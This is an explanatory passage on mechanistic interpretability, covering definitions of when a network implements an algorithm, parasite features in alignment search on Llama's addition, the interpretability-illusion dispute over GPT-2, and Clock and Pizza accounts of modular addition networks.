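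Sun and Toneva tested this on six hand-written programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list, and the other two count or look for duplicates. They turned each program into 100 networks. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between that group and the other. They also compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models on indirect object identification. The averages were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

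These results are encouraging, but they don't establish which algorithm a network runs. Making the variants also requires already knowing which components matter. And the definition depends on which mappings are allowed. Sun and Toneva point out that if every mapping is allowed, the theorem about unrestricted maps implies that even interpretations with nothing in common are equivalent.

### Changes of coordinates that keep a variable intact

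Two networks can also store the same quantities in different coordinates. A concept may occupy a group of coordinates, called a block, and two training runs may produce the same blocks but arrange the coordinates inside them differently. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) work out when an algorithm that fits the first arrangement will also fit the second.

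They prove that an algorithm that fit before the change will always fit after it if the change can be undone, doesn't mix one block with another, and at most moves coordinates to new positions afterward, as long as one keeps track of which block stands for which concept. Any other change makes at least one algorithm stop fitting, although a particular algorithm may still fit.

For example, suppose a network stores two bits, x1 and x2, as separate blocks. We replace them with y1, which is the XOR of x1 and x2, and y2, which is just x2. We lose no information, because x1 is the XOR of y1 and y2. But to set x1 to 0 in the new coordinates, we have to copy y2 into y1, so the value we put there depends on the input.

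Recoding the circuit that copies its answer had much the same effect, because the experimenter had to replace a gate to hold one of the checks fixed. The theorem may give a principled reason to treat that recoding as a change of algorithm, not just of notation.

Zaghw and colleagues assume that someone has already found the right blocks and an algorithm that fits them. They also tried moving interventions between small networks trained on artificial data. This worked for all four networks they used, but they had excluded six others that failed to reconstruct their inputs accurately. Their result helps answer whether an explanation survives retraining, but it is less helpful for the Grenoble networks, where people could disagree about which units belong to which variable.

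They also prove that two mappings that group a network's states the same way differ only in their labels. By that standard, and by Ma and Kanai's, there is no further fact about whether the hidden unit with h = 5x holds 2x or x + 1.

### Which mapping the network relearns faster

Morrison thinks there can be such a fact, and proposes to find it by training the network on a new function. If the network computes 2x + 2 by doubling x and then adding 2, it should learn 4x + 2 quickly, because it only has to change the multiplier. To learn 4x + 4, it also has to change the amount it adds. If it instead adds 1 and then doubles the result, 4x + 4 should be easier, because that is 4(x + 1) and only the multiplier changes, while 4x + 2 is 4(x + ½).

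| What the network does | Changes needed for 4x + 2 | Changes needed for 4x + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x + 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2(x + 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Recalls four memorized answers | 4 | 4 |

(Morrison's abstract gives the last value of 4x + 4, for an input of 4, as 18. It should be 20.)

Morrison offers this as a definition of implementation, not only as a useful test. Under his "learning aptitude definition", a network implements an algorithm *because* of how quickly it learns other mappings.

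Morrison trained two of the 1-8-4-8-1 networks described in the opening section, with different starting weights. Once both had nearly learned 2x + 2, he retrained them on several new mappings. The first network learned 4x + 4 and 8x + 8 faster than 4x + 2 and 8x + 2, while the second did the reverse. He concludes that the first doesn't implement 2x + 2 but might implement 2(x + 1), and that the second doesn't implement 2(x + 1) but might implement 2x + 2. The test can rule out an algorithm, but it can't show that the remaining candidate is the only one that fits.

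A network with one hidden unit makes it easier to see what the test could be detecting. Our earlier example had h = 5x and an output of 0.4h + 2. If we double the output weight to 0.8, we get 4x + 2. A network with h = 5x + 5 and an output of 0.4h also computes 2x + 2, but doubling its output weight gives 4x + 4. The networks differ in whether they add the constant before or after the last multiplication. By Morrison's count of changes, the first implements 2x + 2 and the second implements 2(x + 1), which seems right.

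We can't see this difference by looking for 2x or x + 1 in the activations, because both can be calculated from either hidden unit. Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025) report a consistent finding for larger networks in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural network's algorithm*. They distinguished two kinds of network that compute the same arithmetic function, although decoding the activations and comparing the weights had revealed no difference. They also trained image networks to classify ellipses and used learning speed to separate networks that detect area and circularity independently from networks that detect them jointly.

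However, the number of changes depends on how an algorithm stores its constants. A program for 2x + 2 could store the number 2 once and use it both as the multiplier and as the amount to add. It would still calculate 2x and then add 2, but changing the stored number to 4 would give 4x + 4. By Morrison's test, this program looks like 2(x + 1). So a claim about learning speed has to specify what the system can adjust as well as which steps it takes.

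### The learning rule

Morrison accepts that, on his definition, the algorithm a network implements depends on its learning rule and training data, but he argues that this is less objectionable than it first appears.

Suppose we retrain the network with h = 5x using a rule that directly calculates the best output weight and constant. It would learn 4x + 2 and 4x + 4 in one step each, so the test would no longer favor 2x + 2. Yet changing the retraining rule doesn't change the original network's weights or how it responds to any input or intervention. By this test, two identical copies of a network could implement different algorithms because of how someone plans to retrain them.

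This may be acceptable for a brain, because how it learns is part of what we want to understand. It is much stranger for a network whose weights will never change again. We could use one standard learning rule for every comparison, but we would have to justify that choice.

Some evidence suggests that the problem is less severe in practice. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) used four training methods to produce networks that add two numbers and return the remainder after division by a fixed number. Two of the networks had concentrated circuits, and two had more spread-out ones. When retrained on subtraction, the networks with concentrated circuits took 536 and 616 rounds of training on average, while the others took 1,408 and 1,572. The time depended on the kind of circuit rather than the method that had produced it. In a related comparison, networks with concentrated circuits still retrained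 faster when the retraining steps were three times larger or three times smaller.

These tests varied the original training and the size of the retraining steps, but they didn't compare fundamentally different retraining rules. Also, if a concentrated circuit and a spread-out one can run the same algorithm, learning speed partly measures how a network stores an algorithm. So learning speed is more convincing as evidence about what a network computes than as a definition of it. In a small enough network, we can get similar evidence without a learning rule by changing a weight ourselves and seeing which function the network then computes.

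## The carry digit in a language model's addition

Unrestricted maps can match a network to any algorithm for its task, so many researchers allow only linear ones. But even a map that computes nothing difficult can mislead, and addition provides a clear example.

At school, most people learn to add 27 and 64 by first adding 7 and 4. This gives 11, so they write 1 in the ones column and carry the other 1 to the tens column, where 2 + 6 + 1 is 9. Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, gets more than 99 percent of such sums right. If it uses the school method, it must store somewhere whether there is a carry.

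### Turning 91 into 81

MIB, a 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods, describes the school method of addition as an algorithm with three intermediate variables: the sum of the ones digits, the sum of the tens digits, and the carry, which is 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 9.

We can test for the carry digit with an interchange intervention. The carry digit is 1 in 27 + 64 and 0 in 18 + 11. If we run the model on 27 + 64 but replace the carry digit with the one from 18 + 11, the answer should change from 91 to 81.

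Sutter and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for the carry in Llama's activations at the end of the prompt. Rotations failed to find it, consistent with the benchmark's published results. The team then tried a slightly more flexible map, which rotates the whole activation vector and then applies an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates. In practice, this second step only stretches or shrinks the plane of those two coordinates along two perpendicular axes. They trained the map on 34,400 pairs of sums and tested it on 1,000 others. In layer 20, at least 96.6 percent of the swaps gave the answer that the school method predicts.

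This would be strong evidence for a carry by the standard that researchers applied to the pair-comparing network. But Sutter and colleagues argue that the map picked out what they call a parasite feature, by joining two directions that the model doesn't connect. One direction separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and the other shifts the answer by ten.

### A subject's gender and a verb's number

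To show how this can happen, Sutter and colleagues invented a grammar rule that no English speaker follows. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" takes "is" and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are". A competent language model won't follow the rule, so we shouldn't be able to find a map from the model to it.

Suppose a layer has two perpendicular directions, g and n. Masculine subjects are at g = −1 and feminine ones at g = 1, but later layers don't use g to select a verb. They produce a plural verb if n is above 1 and a singular verb if n is below −1. Every singular subject is at n = −3.

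We can also describe the layer with the coordinates g and m, where m = n − 3g. This map is linear and invertible. For the man, m is −3 + 3 = 0. If we replace his g with the woman's and leave m alone, we get g = 1 and m = 0. Since n = m + 3g, n becomes 3, and the model outputs "are". Holding m fixed forced n to change along with g, even though the replacement appears to change only the gender.

Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists if some direction separates the two kinds of input, some direction controls the output, and inputs of the same kind are close together compared with inputs of different kinds. Suppose g varies by up to 0.1 in either direction within each gender. A man and a woman then differ by at least 1.8, and n has to rise by more than 4, so the multiplier in the map must be greater than about 2.2. Two men can differ by 0.2, and swapping one for the other must raise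 n by less than 2, so the multiplier must be less than 10. Our multiplier of 3 meets both requirements. If the inputs of each kind were too spread out, no multiplier could meet both.

A rotation can't amplify differences. In this example, it can pass on at most half of the difference in g, which is only 1, but n has to rise by more than 4. Rotations can still produce parasite features, as a second theorem shows, but only if the first direction separates the inputs much more widely. This may be why rotations failed to find the carry while a map that can stretch a plane succeeded.

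The first proof has a gap when we apply it to the invented grammar. It shows that a swap between two sentences about women leaves the verb unchanged, but the verb was already "is" and the rule requires "are". In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues counted no change as the right result for such pairs. The model also breaks the rule without a swap, so it doesn't implement the rule under the full definition. This excludes the grammar example but not the carry, because Llama adds correctly.

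The team then looked for the gender rule in real models. In Pythia 1B, maps that could stretch a plane were much better than rotations at making gender control the verb. In GPT-2 medium, rotations did about as well. In its best layer, each kind of map raised the odds of the intended verb roughly twelvefold. The team doesn't know why, but the rotations may have been finding parasite features too.

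### Whether Llama stores a carry

The grammar task shows that parasite features exist in real models, but not that the carry is one of them. The team ran three further experiments on Llama to test this.

In the first experiment, they moved randomly chosen sums to points all over the plane that the map had found. Ordinary sums form two groups along one diagonal, one with a carry and one without, and both lie in a region where the answer stays the same. Moving along the other diagonal raises or lowers the answer by ten. For comparison, they mapped a feature that Pythia 1B does use, whether a subject is singular or plural. There, ordinary sentences already lie in the regions that produce the right verbs.

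A sum either has a carry or it doesn't, so giving a carry to 27 + 64, which already has one, should leave the answer at 91. But if the regions are as uniform as Sutter and colleagues describe, moving 27 + 64 into the region that adds ten should produce 101. If it does, the region is changing the answer directly rather than setting a carry.

In the second experiment, the team trained maps to make the carry shift the answer by an amount other than ten. No version of the school method has a carry that adds three, for example. Yet for every amount from 1 to 9, at least 96.6 percent of the swaps worked. This experiment plays the same role as a control task for a probe. It is the best evidence against the carry, because if the same kind of map finds a carry worth three as readily as a carry worth ten, finding the one worth ten is very little evidence that the model uses it.

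In the third experiment, they removed the plane from layer 20. Llama's accuracy was 98.8 percent, compared with 99.1 percent before the removal and an average of 99.12 percent when they removed random planes instead. Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 produce a carry, so a model that lost its only record of the carry should get many more sums wrong than Llama did.

The team warns that models can compensate for missing parts, so a small loss doesn't prove that the plane was unused. The removal may also have come too late in the calculation. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama 3 8B, a close relative of Llama 3.1, and could read the answer at the end of the prompt from layer 16 onward. If Llama 3.1 is similar, it may have finished with any carry before layer 20, and the removal would show only that the plane isn't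 needed after that.

Sutter and colleagues also say they haven't fully defined what makes two directions "causally independent". They suggest that it should usually be enough if the directions concern unrelated properties of the training data, or if moving along one has no effect on the output boundary along the other. The grammar task meets the first condition because gender and verb number are unrelated in English, but the carry doesn't, because it helps determine the tens digit in any correct sum. The case against the carry map therefore depends on the experiments, which show that the map is poor evidence for a carry. The team accepts that Llama might still store one in a non-linear form.

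### An earlier dispute about GPT-2

Researchers had already argued about a similar problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that a swap along one direction can open a path through the network that is normally inactive. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x using three hidden units:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x
output = 2h2 + h3

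The output does not depend on h1, so that direction is called disconnected. The direction h2 is called dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0 in ordinary runs. Only h3 carries the input to the output.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and swap in activations from 5, but only along the direction halfway between h1 and h2. The swap splits the difference in h1, which is 4, equally between the two units. The hidden layer changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the network gives the intended output, 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, even though h3 hasn't changed.

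Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, in the task of naming Juana and not Kristi. They searched for a direction that holds the order of the names, first in the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute very little, and then in the main vector that every layer adds to, just after layer 8. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100 percent means that the model, on average, prefers the wrong name.

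| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole main vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the main vector | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

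If the direction in the MLP held the order of the names, swapping the whole MLP should have moved that information too, but the swap had a slight opposite effect. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units and only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden layer are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on its output. A search can therefore combine many disconnected directions with dormant ones. The team even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

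Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, replied a few weeks later in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They said that if a swap changes 4.2 percent of predictions, the search has failed to find anything. They also objected to measuring the reduction in preference. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, so a part that accounts for half of the preference matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

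The more important objection was to the word "illusion". Training doesn't force activations to avoid directions that later layers ignore, so a good representation may lie partly along them. Wu and colleagues tried to show this with the three-unit network. They took the direction of h3, which everyone agrees is a good one, and removed its disconnected part. This left (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along that direction gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5. By the test in the table, h3 would therefore be an illusion.

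However, this result depends on leaving the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2) unscaled. Makelov and colleagues define a swap using directions of length 1. If we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the output is 5 and h3 passes the test. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales, but say that this makes the result worse. The direction between h1 and h2 also passes, because removing its disconnected part leaves the same direction. Only one direction in this hidden layer affects the output, so the test can't separate good mappings from bad ones here. The general point that a good representation can have a disconnected part doesn't depend on this example.

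The two teams disagree less about GPT-2 than they appear to in their exchange. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, about 4 percent of swaps in the MLP succeeded, compared with 70 percent of those in the main vector. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the version of Makelov's paper that appeared at a conference in 2024.

Sutter and colleagues treat these illusions as a special case of parasite features. They object to joining an unrelated direction to the one that separates the inputs, whether or not the separating direction is disconnected. That direction may hold something the model uses for another purpose, such as gender, which matters for choosing "he" or "she".

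### What it means for a network to use something

The dispute helps make more exact the condition that the network itself should use what the mapping picks out. In ordinary runs, an earlier part of the network has to write the quantity in some form, and a later part has to read it in that same form. With a parasite feature, the writing and reading involve different directions. The inputs differ along one direction, the output responds to changes along the other, and only the mapping connects them.

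Makelov and colleagues checked both halves for the direction in GPT-2's main vector. The direction receives its signal from the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit. They also calculated, without running any swaps, which direction the name movers' attention is most sensitive to. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was 0.78 for these two directions, whereas for two random directions it would typically be about 0.03. This is much better evidence than a successful swap alone, but it was possible only because other researchers had already worked out which heads matter.

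The condition is harder to apply when the choice of coordinates is in dispute. Makelov and colleagues concede that in their three-unit network, rotating the hidden layer makes the suspect direction look like the one that carries the input. They reply that in GPT-2 a similar change would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the main vector. This reply is reasonable for a transformer, whose architecture keeps these components apart, but it wouldn't help with a single layer of interchangeable units.

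### Adding without a carry

The school method is one of several ways to add. Llama 3.1 8B receives any number up to 999 as a single token, the unit of text that a model processes, so the 2 and the 7 in 27 are not separate inputs. Researchers have proposed at least three other accounts of how language models add, none of which needs a carry.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent each number as a position on a line and on several circles, which together make a kind of helix. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, 27 is seven tenths of the way around and 64 is four tenths. Adding the two angles gives eleven tenths, which is one full turn and another tenth, so the last digit of 27 + 64 is 1. On the circle that repeats every 100, 27 hundredths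 and 64 hundredths make 91 hundredths. The full turn on the first circle doesn't have to be carried to the second, because the second circle adds 27 and 64 in full.

There is good evidence that the models use these helices. In GPT-J, the researchers fitted a helix to the activations for a number, then replaced the real activations with the fitted values. In the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations. When they instead used the same number of directions, chosen only because the activations vary most along them, the logit rose by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the method doesn't work with just any arrangement. Removing the helix did about as much damage as removing the whole activation vector, whereas removing Llama's supposed carry did almost none.

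The evidence for how the models add is weaker. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads in GPT-J copy both helices to the end of the prompt, MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn this into an answer. They suspect that the combining step uses trigonometric identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

but they couldn't find this calculation in the model. They take the helix for the sum as compelling evidence of their "Clock" algorithm. But if a model stores every number as a helix, then any method of finding 91 might leave a helix for 91 behind.

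Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. They concluded that these models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm or memorized sums. One neuron in Llama 3 8B, for example, activates on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Another might respond to a different pattern in the inputs. Each neuron adds a little to the logit of the right answer, and together they make it the highest.

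About 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. The researchers matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to at least one heuristic. However, they wrote the list of heuristics after looking at the neurons, and a match required an overlap of just over 60 percent, so the labels fit the neurons more loosely than readers might assume from the 91 percent figure.

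The third account comes from researchers at Anthropic, who used attribution graphs in 2025 to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They described two parallel paths, one that estimates the answer's rough size and one that works out its last digit. For 27 + 64, an estimate between 87 and 96 would be enough to determine the answer, since 91 is the only number in that range that ends in 1. When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one.

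### Which accounts can be true together

| Account | Models | What the model works out along the way |
|---|---|---|
| School method | Llama 3.1 8B | Column sums and a carry |
| Helices | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Positions of both numbers and their sum on a line and circles |
| Heuristics | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | Many separate patterns in the inputs and the result |
| Parallel paths | Claude 3.5 Haiku | A rough sum and a last digit |

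The last three accounts overlap a great deal. A helix represents a number's rough size with the line and the largest circle, and its last digit with the circle that repeats every ten. The activity of a neuron that responds to sums ending in 1 also repeats every ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activity of the important neurons in GPT-J varies with the two numbers and their sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100. So one study may be describing how a model stores numbers while the other describes what individual neurons do with them.

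The two accounts disagree about whether the model adds in stages. The Clock algorithm forms the sum first and then reads the answer from it, while in Nikankin and colleagues' account the heuristics combine in no particular order. One could test this in GPT-J by replacing the helix for the sum with one for a different sum just before MLP 19. If the later neurons depend only on the sum, they should all switch to promoting the new answer. Any that still depend on the original two numbers should continue to promote the old one. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that the later neurons depend mainly on the sum, which supports stages, at least in GPT-J.

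The school method is a real alternative to the parallel paths, but a model that never carries could still contain everything needed for a parasitic carry. Adding the last digits of the two numbers and subtracting the last digit of their sum always gives 10 if there is a carry and 0 if there isn't. For 27 + 64 this is 7 + 4 − 1 = 10, and for 18 + 11 it is 8 + 1 − 9 = 0. So if a layer stores all three digits in linear form, some direction in it separates sums with a carry from sums without one, even if no part of the model computes a carry. A layer that stores the rough size of the answer will probably also have a direction that shifts it by ten. Sutter and colleagues found such a pair of directions.

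A different swap could help decide between the two methods. Suppose we run the model on 27 + 64 and replace only the last digit of the answer with the 9 from 18 + 11. If the model uses the school method, the carry stays at 1, so the tens digit is still 9 and the answer is 99. If it uses parallel paths, it still estimates a sum of around 91, so the answer is 89, the nearest number ending in 9. The experimenter would have to choose what to swap without training a map to produce either answer, since we have seen that a trained map can easily shift an answer by ten. She could fit the last digit to ordinary activations, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with their helices, and then run the swap.

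Llama 3.1 8B would be the best model for this experiment because researchers have looked for both a carry and a helix in it. The helix for the sum affected the answer less in Llama than in the other two models, possibly because Llama's MLPs are designed differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore allow that the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses at once.

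## Modular addition networks checked against their weights

The evidence about how Llama adds comes mostly from its activations. When a network is small and only does addition, researchers can also compare a proposed algorithm with the weights. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, using a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. It outputs the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so its answer to 100 + 50 is 37. Interpretability researchers often cite this work as their best evidence that a trained network can run a definite algorithm.

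### Adding angles on a circle

A clock face adds modulo 12. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because the hour hand passes 12 and starts again. Nanda and colleagues claim that their network does something similar on a circle with p numbers:

1. It puts a at the angle 2πka/p and b at the angle 2πkb/p, and stores the cosine and sine of each. The whole number k is the frequency, which determines how far around the circle one moves when adding 1.
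2. It combines these values into the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b, using the identity for cos(x + y) from the previous section and a similar one for sin(x + y).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).
4. It repeats this for several frequencies, adds up the scores, and outputs the answer with the highest total.

For p = 5 and k = 1, consecutive numbers are 72 degrees apart. The scores for 3 + 4 are:

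| Possible answer c | 7 − c | Angle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 504° | −0.81 |
| 1 | 6 | 432° | 0.31 |
| 2 | 5 | 360° | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 288° | 0.31 |
| 4 | 3 | 216° | −0.81 |

The answer is 2, the remainder when 7 is divided by 5. The network doesn't have to carry or divide, because the cosine repeats every full turn.

In larger circles, a single frequency gives some wrong answers nearly the same score as the right one. For p = 113 and k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, almost a full turn. The network uses five frequencies. If they all count equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 in total, compared with 5 for the right one.

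### What the weights show

The first evidence was that the network's internals are periodic. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, showed that only six of the 56 possible frequencies are significant in the vectors for the 113 numbers. Later parts of the network use five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention weights and the neurons' activations also vary periodically with the inputs. This suggests that the network stores numbers on circles, but a network could do that and still add them in some other way.

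The weights provide more specific evidence. The network in effect computes its logits by multiplying the activations of 512 neurons by a matrix with one row for each possible answer. If the network uses the proposed algorithm, the row for answer c should be a weighted sum of ten fixed patterns, two for each frequency k, with weights proportional to cos(2πkc/113) and sin(2πkc/113). The difference between the real matrix and this formula had a norm less than 0.55 percent of the matrix's own. Nanda and colleagues then measured the neurons' activations along those ten directions. The cosine and sine of 2πk(a + b)/113 explained between 93 and 98 percent of the variance in these measurements.

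The directions came from the weights that read the layer. The next step was to check that the earlier parts of the network write the predicted quantity along them. This is a good way to avoid parasite features, because no map was trained to find directions that made swaps give the predicted output.

Ablations supported the same conclusion. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the network much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70 percent. Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' activations halved the loss, and removing them made the network worse than uniform guessing. Replacing the logits with a fitted version of the formula reduced the loss by about 80 percent, but this is weaker evidence because the formula gives the right answers whether or not the network uses it.

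The formula explains 95 percent of the variance in the logits. The network does better without most of what the formula omits, so much of the remainder is probably noise. In 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explains at least 85 percent of the variance, the team's standard for a good fit. A more important gap is in the second step, which requires multiplying a cosine for a by a cosine for b, while the neurons can only take weighted sums and replace negative results with zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that the right products come out but not how the neurons compute them.

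The algorithm also helped explain grokking, a sudden late rise in a network's accuracy on examples it wasn't trained on. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon memorized them, but it did badly on the others until about round 10,000 of training. By tracking the five frequencies, the team found that the network had been building the algorithm gradually since about round 1,400. A mapping unrelated to how the network works would probably not have revealed this.

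### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this algorithm the Clock and described a different one in similar networks trained to add modulo 59. One of the networks had ordinary attention, and another had attention fixed to give both numbers equal weight.

The second network also puts the numbers on circles. But instead of adding the angles, it takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the center, as these pairs for p = 5 show:

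| Pair | Angle of midpoint | Distance from center | Angle doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 72° | 1.00 | 144° |
| 0, 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 144° |
| 3, 4 | 252° | 0.81 | 504°, or 144° |

Since 144° is the position of 2, the network can find the answer by doubling the midpoint's angle. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza because the lines for different sums divide the circle into slices.

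The Pizza's scores are the Clock's scores multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the center. The right answer therefore scores 0.81 for 3 + 4 but only 0.31 for 0 + 2. If two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the center and doesn't determine their sum. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have this same midpoint but different sums. With an odd p, no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close, so the network needs several circles. The Pizza network got 32.8 percent of sums right when the team kept only one circle and 91.4 percent when they kept three.

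The two algorithms give the same final answers but different logits. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's logit varies among input pairs (a, b) with the same difference a − b, as a fraction of its overall variation. A low value means that the logit depends mainly on the difference, as it does in the Pizza algorithm. The value was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one. The researchers also reduced the fixed-attention network to a single circle and compared its logits with both algorithms' formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance and the Clock formula 75 percent.

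Another test compares how the logits respond to small changes in the vectors for a and b. The Pizza algorithm depends only on the average of the two vectors, so the two responses should be identical. Their similarity was 99 percent in the network with fixed attention and 33 percent in the other. The 99 percent result is weaker evidence for the Pizza algorithm, because fixed attention averages the two vectors whatever the weights are. The averaging step is therefore "generic" as *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* uses the term, meaning that it fits the architecture under any weights, rather than "specific", which means that it depends on the particular weights that training produced.

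In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how the neurons double the angle. Each neuron has its own direction, is most active when the midpoint lies in that direction, and raises the scores of answers at twice that angle. For 3 + 4, the midpoint is at 252°, so neurons with directions near 252° are active. The contributions from either side balance, so the scores peak at twice that angle, 504°, which is the same as 144°. With infinitely many neurons spread evenly around the circle, the contributions would sum to an integral that gives exactly the right shape of scores. A real network approximates this integral, as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve, with one rectangle for each neuron. In the network they studied most closely, the error was between 3 and 5 percent.

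They also found that the Clock formula explained 98 percent of the variance in the complete logits of this supposed Pizza network, while the Pizza formula explained 86 percent. Each neuron also responds weakly to a second frequency, usually double its main one. This second response adds most to the right answer when the midpoint is near the center. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the extra circles from these second frequencies but thought they played little part in the predictions. The network does take midpoints, but its output looks like the Clock's because the second response corrects for the Pizza's main weakness.

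### One algorithm or several

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem shows when a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, since 7 × 13 = 91 and no other number in that range has both remainders.

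A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors, but a neuron can still narrow the options approximately. With frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are almost next to each other on the circle, so a neuron that is active when the answer is 30 will also be active for 22 and 38, and somewhat less for 14 and 46. Neurons with other frequencies are active for other sets, and the right answer is the one that all the sets share. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p. They also found that the number in trained networks closely follows a logarithmic curve, with either type of attention or none.

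McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order, one using a linked list and the other a queue. The versions of Euclid's algorithm are related in a similar way. A network that runs the Pizza can also run the more abstract algorithm, so McCracken and colleagues can accept that Zhong and colleagues found a difference. However, the abstract algorithm is less informative about a particular network. For example, we can't use it to predict whether the logits depend on the difference between a and b.

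Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied whole groups of neurons across hundreds of circuits. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they argue that networks with fixed attention and networks with trainable attention represent the numbers in geometrically equivalent ways. If they are right, the Clock and the Pizza are not separate algorithms even at the more detailed level.

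These accounts differ mainly on how networks combine the two numbers. All of them include periodic features at several frequencies, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar features even in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. The claim that these networks add using waves of a few frequencies is therefore much better established than any particular account of how they combine the numbers.

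### Combining shuffles

The numbers used in modular addition form a group under that operation. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining them, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards also form a group. A network can learn to take two shuffles and output the single shuffle equivalent to doing both.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, extended the Clock to such groups. On their account, a network represents each shuffle as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), by Stander and colleagues, studied the same kind of network and proposed a different algorithm. In this algorithm, each neuron typically corresponds to a set of shuffles, such as the 24 that move the second card to fourth place.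 The neuron is almost inactive if the combined shuffle belongs to its set, and otherwise it favors answers outside the set.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that individual neurons have both properties. Each matrix rearranges a small set of points. These can be the corners of a tetrahedron for four cards, or five evenly spaced points in four dimensions for five cards. A neuron's input weights depend on where each shuffle sends one of these points, so all shuffles that send that point to the same place get the same weight. This explains the sets that Stander and colleagues noticed.

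It also explains why networks learn one type of four-dimensional matrix more often than another. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of points. The more common type can work with five points, which takes 25 neurons, while the other needs at least ten points and 100 neurons.

Stander and colleagues tested their coset account with interventions and warned that researchers should treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have thoroughly tested it. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that they knew could not fit the coset account, and the results again favored that account. They concluded that these interventions can be strong evidence against an explanation but only weak evidence for one.

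### Proofs that depend on an explanation

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test. We can prove that a network gets at least a certain share of inputs right by running it on every input, but that takes a long time. If we understand how the network works, we should be able to prove nearly as high a share with less calculation.

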